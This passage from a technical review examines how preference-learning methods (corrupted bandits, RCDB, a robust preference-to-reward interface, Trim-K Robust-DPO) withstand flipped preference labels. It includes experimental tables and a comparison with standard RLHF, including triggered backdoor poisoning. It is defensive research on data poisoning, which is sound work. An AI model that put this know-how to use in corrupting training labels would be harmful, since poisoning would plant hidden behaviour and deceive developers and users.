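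If the learner doesn't know $C$, its regret bound has an additional $C^2$ term. At 42,537 rounds, this term alone reaches $T$ once $C$ is about 206. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that some such weakness is unavoidable for a learner that performs well when nobody attacks. If a learner guarantees a regret of at most $R_0$ without corruption, and $R_0$ is no more than $T/16$, there is a two-armed bandit in which a corruption of $2R_0$ makes its regret grow linearly with $T$. A learner that guaranteed a regret of at most 206 would be vulnerable to a corruption of 412, or about 1% of the rounds. One that accepted a regret of 2,000 without corruption might tolerate more. Zuo's defence involves the same trade-off, because its constant exploration reduces reward in every round.

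### Contextual dueling bandits

Di and colleagues studied a version of the problem closer to RLHF. In each round the learner receives a context, which corresponds to a prompt, and picks two actions to compare. The attacker sees the pair and the true label, then decides whether to flip the label. $C$ is the number of flips.

Their algorithm, RCDB, gives each comparison a weight in the estimate. Let $\phi$ be the difference between the two actions' features, and let $\Sigma$ be a matrix that summarises the comparisons so far. The weight is

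$$w=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\phi^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}}\right\}$$

The square root is large when few earlier comparisons varied in the direction of $\phi$. Such a comparison could move the estimate a long way, so RCDB gives it less weight. The constant $\alpha$ is proportional to $1/C$, which makes the learner more sceptical when it expects more flips. RCDB also adds an exploration bonus when it picks a pair, favouring comparisons in the directions where it knows least. The regret is then of order

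$$\frac{d\sqrt T+d\,C}{\kappa}$$

and Di and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Under the Bradley-Terry model the slope is tiny when one response is far better than the other. If the reward weights and features have length at most 1, dividing by $\kappa$ multiplies the bound by about 9.5. If the weights can have length 3, it multiplies the bound by about 405.

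A second version of the algorithm, specific to Bradley-Terry, removes $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term. $\kappa$ stays in the corruption term because an attacker who sees the pairs can flip only comparisons with a clear winner, where the slope of the logistic function is smallest.

A developer who doesn't know how many labels are false has to set a tolerance. RCDB keeps its guarantee if the true number of flips is below the tolerance, and may lose a constant amount in every round if it is above. A tolerance of order $\sqrt T$ does not increase the order of the regret, and Di and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can be nearly optimal without an attack and also withstand more than that order of flips. Ignoring constants, the limit is 206 flips in 42,537 comparisons (0.48%) and 1,000 in a million (0.1%). So a robust learner that is nearly optimal without an attack tolerates a smaller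 share of false labels as the number of comparisons grows, though this share shrinks much more slowly than the share that defeats UCB.

### A known number of flips per comparison

Yang, Lyu and colleagues followed their attack on the preference-to-reward interface with a defence, which assumes that the attacker can flip at most $C$ of the $m$ labels annotators give each trajectory. If the trajectory wins a share $\bar o$ of its comparisons with the reference, the robust interface raises that share to

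$$o'=\bar o+\frac{C}{C+m}\,(1-\bar o)=\frac{m\bar o+C}{m+C}$$

before converting it into a reward. The right-hand form amounts to adding $C$ comparisons that the trajectory won. The intention is to keep the learner exploring trajectories that an attacker may have made look bad.

Suppose $m$ is 1,000 and honest annotators prefer moving right over the reference 650 times, while the attacker's target wins 500 times. An attacker who flips 50 labels lowers moving right to 600 wins, and the correction turns the two shares into 61.9% and 52.4%. With 200 flips, moving right falls to 450 wins, below the target. The correction gives 54.2% and 58.3%, so the order stays wrong, because applying the same adjustment to every trajectory can't reverse a ranking.

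The real protection comes from collecting enough labels to make $C$ negligible. The proof requires at least as many labels per trajectory as the ordinary interface needs, and also

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{32\,C\sqrt d}{\alpha\,\epsilon_0}$$

with $d$, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon_0$ as in the earlier formula for $m$. With the settings of the grid-world test, this condition limits the flips to about one label in 1.6 million.

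In the test, the attacker flipped about 5 million of the 8 trillion simulated labels for each trajectory that didn't move down. The agent took the best action in 97.72% of 25 million steps, 104 steps fewer than the ordinary interface did without an attack. But flips that rare change a trajectory's winning share by less than 0.000001, so the ordinary interface would probably have withstood the attack too. The paper reports no run of it under the same limited attack. To make moving right look no better than moving down, an attacker would have to flip 15% of the labels for moving right, more than 200,000 times the tolerated share.

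### Trimming a fixed dataset

A learner with a finished dataset can't explore, so robust methods for offline RLHF aim to keep the trained model close to the one that clean labels would have produced. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two such methods for DPO, starting from the constant gradient shift that each label flip causes in a log-linear model. The shift has length $s_i=\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, where $v_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Swapping the responses doesn't change this length, so the defender can calculate it from a dataset the attacker has already corrupted.

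Trim-K Robust-DPO drops the $K$ pairs with the largest shifts, where $K$ is an upper limit on the number of flips, and trains on the rest. It is not designed to identify false labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives those $K$ pairs less weight, and the pair with the largest shift gets the least.

Write $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th largest shift. For any set of at most $K$ flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the clean DPO gradient by at most

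$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

The first part accounts for the effect of discarding pairs that may be honest, and the second covers the flips that remain after trimming. Dividing the total by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the final weights can move, provided that training stays within a bounded region around the reference model.

Plain DPO has a smaller limit. Without trimming, $K$ flips can move the gradient by at most $\sum_{j\le K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is only part of the first term. If 212 of 42,537 pairs are flipped and every shift is as large as the model allows, the limit is about $0.03\beta$ with Trim-K, compared with the earlier $0.01\beta$ for plain DPO. The theorem therefore limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming reduces it, and Yang and colleagues say that it doesn't rank the methods.

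The main experiment flipped 30% of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. It measured the KL divergence between each model and a DPO model trained on clean labels. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. "Penalty" in the table means an extra term in the loss that pulls the weights back towards the reference model.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the largest shifts | Flips aimed at a target policy (BMP-A) |
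|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO corrected for random label noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. Against BMP-A it did worse than no defence, because the discarded pairs included only 42% of the flipped ones. The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips, but against both kinds of aimed flips it was much further from the clean model than plain DPO, so a method's tolerance of careless annotators isn't evidence that it can tolerate an attacker. WDPO, which was designed for shifts in the data, did best against BMP-A, at 0.103.

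A second experiment varied the share of labels that BMP-A flipped, using three datasets, 6,000 training pairs from each, and three random seeds. Its figures measure divergence over two responses per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Dataset | Flips | Plain DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
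| Stanford Human Preferences | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

At 5%, the defences with a penalty moved the model further from clean DPO than the attack did. At 30% they helped on every dataset, but the penalty accounted for nearly all of the gain. Most successful attacks on language models used rates of 5% or less, where this kind of defence does more harm than it prevents. That comparison is loose, since the defence experiments used log-linear policies on frozen text features and attacks without a trigger. In the larger experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 pairs had a shift of zero, probably because the researchers cut each prompt and response to a combined 256 tokens and long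 prompts left no room for the response.

Choosing $K$ is also difficult. With 20% of labels flipped, Yang and colleagues tried values of $K$ that assumed limits from 0% to 32%. Trimming with a penalty beat plain DPO at every value, even $K=0$, which leaves only the penalty. Trimming without the penalty generally made results worse. They could pick a good $K$ by comparing their models with the clean model, which a real defender wouldn't have.

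### What standard RLHF has in common with these learners

| Protective feature | Robust learners that have it | Standard preference training |
|---|---|---|
| A stated limit on corruption | All of the methods above that know $C$ or $K$ | None |
| Less weight for comparisons in poorly covered directions | RCDB | Every pair counts once |
| Deliberate exploration | Phased elimination, RCDB, robust preference-to-reward interface | Responses sampled from the model, or a finished dataset |
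| Many labels for one comparison | Robust preference-to-reward interface | Usually one |
| Dropping influential pairs | Trim-K | None |
| A pull towards the starting model | The penalty in the DPO experiments | The drift penalty, set by $\beta$ |

Most of the rows don't match. With one label per pair, a limit of one flip per pair would let an attacker falsify the whole dataset. RCDB's weights for triggered prompts would also differ most from ordinary training, because at first hardly any comparisons cover the trigger's direction.

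The pull towards the starting model does resemble the protection in a learner built to resist corruption. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that weakening the drift penalty made poisoned models more harmful, which fits the DPO results above. However, the penalty limits what the model learns from honest data as well as from poisoned data, and in the first DPO experiment it alone moved an unattacked model by 0.069.

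RLHF more closely resembles a bandit result in which the learner has no built-in defence. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the best estimate, is robust to corruption when the contexts it meets are diverse enough. It doesn't know $C$ or explore on purpose, but the varied contexts lead it to try different actions, and its extra regret is close to the best possible. A preference dataset with tens of thousands of different prompts, labelled regardless of what the model has learned, supplies honest evidence in much the same way, and an attacker who wants harmful answers for everyone has to outweigh that evidence.

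That evidence doesn't cover a secret trigger, and iterative DPO supplies less of it as responses disappear from the model's output.
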